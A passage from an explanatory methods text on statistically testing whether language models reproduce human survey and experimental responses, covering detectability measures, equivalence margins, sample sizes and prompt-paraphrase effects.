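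A simpler check is to compare the model with a baseline that uses the same pooled human distribution in every condition. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulated a Korean experiment on buying instant noodles, whose data had never been public. The models reproduced the differences between conditions reasonably well. But for the number of packets people bought, no model came as close to the human distributions as the pooled baseline did, including some models that matched the averages well.

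### A statistical Turing test

Texts have no natural scale on which to measure a mean or a spread. Helm, Priebe and Yang (2023), in *A Statistical Turing Test for Generative Models*, instead measure how much better than chance a classifier can tell human from machine output:

1 − (classifier's error rate / error rate of guessing)

The result is 0 if the classifier does no better than guessing and 1 if it is always right. A machine is called τ-undetectable if the result is at most τ. Here τ is a margin, unrelated to the τ used for differences between panels. If half the texts are human and the classifier is wrong 20% of the time, the result is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6.

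This measure equals the total variation distance when there are equal numbers of human and machine texts and the classifier is the best possible. In the invented example, such a classifier could identify the source of a single answer 75% of the time. It would also correctly identify which of the two most distant human panels an answer came from 58% of the time, so requiring that it do no better than chance on human and machine texts would be too strict.

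Helm and colleagues allow for variation among people by requiring the researcher to say whose output counts as human, such as one painter, a school of painters, or a class of students learning to paint like them. A machine's paintings may be undetectable among the school's but easy to tell from any one member's. If a claim covers several kinds of content, the combined detectability can be as high as that of the most detectable kind.

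Helm and colleagues tried the method on GPT-4 and the earlier ChatGPT model, using 100 human and 100 machine texts from each of four sources. Averaged over four detection methods, GPT-4's results ranged from 0.29 for medical answers to 0.45 for stories and for introductions to Wikipedia articles, equivalent to classifiers being right about 65% to 73% of the time. The estimates have no confidence intervals. With 200 texts, a 90% interval for one detector would extend about 0.11 either way. A low figure would also apply only to the detectors tried, since a better one might find a difference they missed, and Helm and colleagues expect such an arms race between detectors and models.

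### What a broad claim requires

A claim that a model answers like the public, with no quantity specified, implies that it matches people on averages, spread, subgroup differences and sensitivity to wording. The model then has to pass a separate test for each quantity, and the hardest test determines the sample size. With 400 answers each from the model and from people, a perfect model would almost always pass on the ratio of spreads and usually pass on the mean, but it could never pass on the gap between two equal subgroups, because the 90% interval would be too wide to fit within the margin. With 1,700 answers a side, it would have an 80% chance of passing on one such gap, but only a one-in-three chance of passing on five independent gaps. Raising the chance of passing on all five to 80% would take about 2,700 answers a side. Naming two or three quantities that matter for the intended use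 is more practical than claiming general likeness.

To make a claim about questions that weren't asked, the researcher must also treat the questions as a sample. Suppose 20 questions are drawn at random from a large pool, and each gets 400 answers from people and 400 from a model. The model is 1 point too high on average, but its error varies between questions with a standard deviation of 8 points. If the claim is only about these 20 questions, the 90% interval for the average error is about 0.3 to 1.7 points. If the claim is about the whole pool, the standard error must be calculated from the variation between questions, and the interval widens to −2.1 to 4.1 points. Collecting more answers to the same 20 questions would hardly narrow this wider interval.

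The model's average error still passes with a 5-point margin, but errors in opposite directions cancel out in that average. If the errors follow a bell curve, the model is more than 5 points off on over half the questions in the pool. A claim about the share of questions on which the model is within the margin would be more useful. If the model were within the margin on all 20 questions, the researcher could say with 95% confidence that it would be on at least 86% of the pool. Showing this for at least 95% of the pool would take 59 questions, all within the margin.

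The wording of a prompt is also a sample from many possible wordings. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, wrote 50 paraphrases of a customer's wish to buy sneakers, split them into two halves, and asked simulated shoppers whether they would be interested in the product. Both halves described the same thing, yet standard tests found a significant difference more than 80% of the time in some settings. A paraphrase tends to push all the simulated shoppers in the same direction, so adding shoppers doesn't average its effect away. Their solution is to average over the shoppers first, then test the differences between paraphrases. They tested for a difference, but an equivalence test needs the same correction. For nearly every model, adding paraphrases also increased power more than repeating the same ones.

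None of this helps if the new questions come from a different pool than the tested ones. GPT-4o-mini's correlation of .99 came from scenarios that psychologists had already published, which may have been in the model's training data. Drawing more scenarios from the same literature would have made that figure more precise, but it would not have predicted the correlation of .53 on the reworded scenarios.
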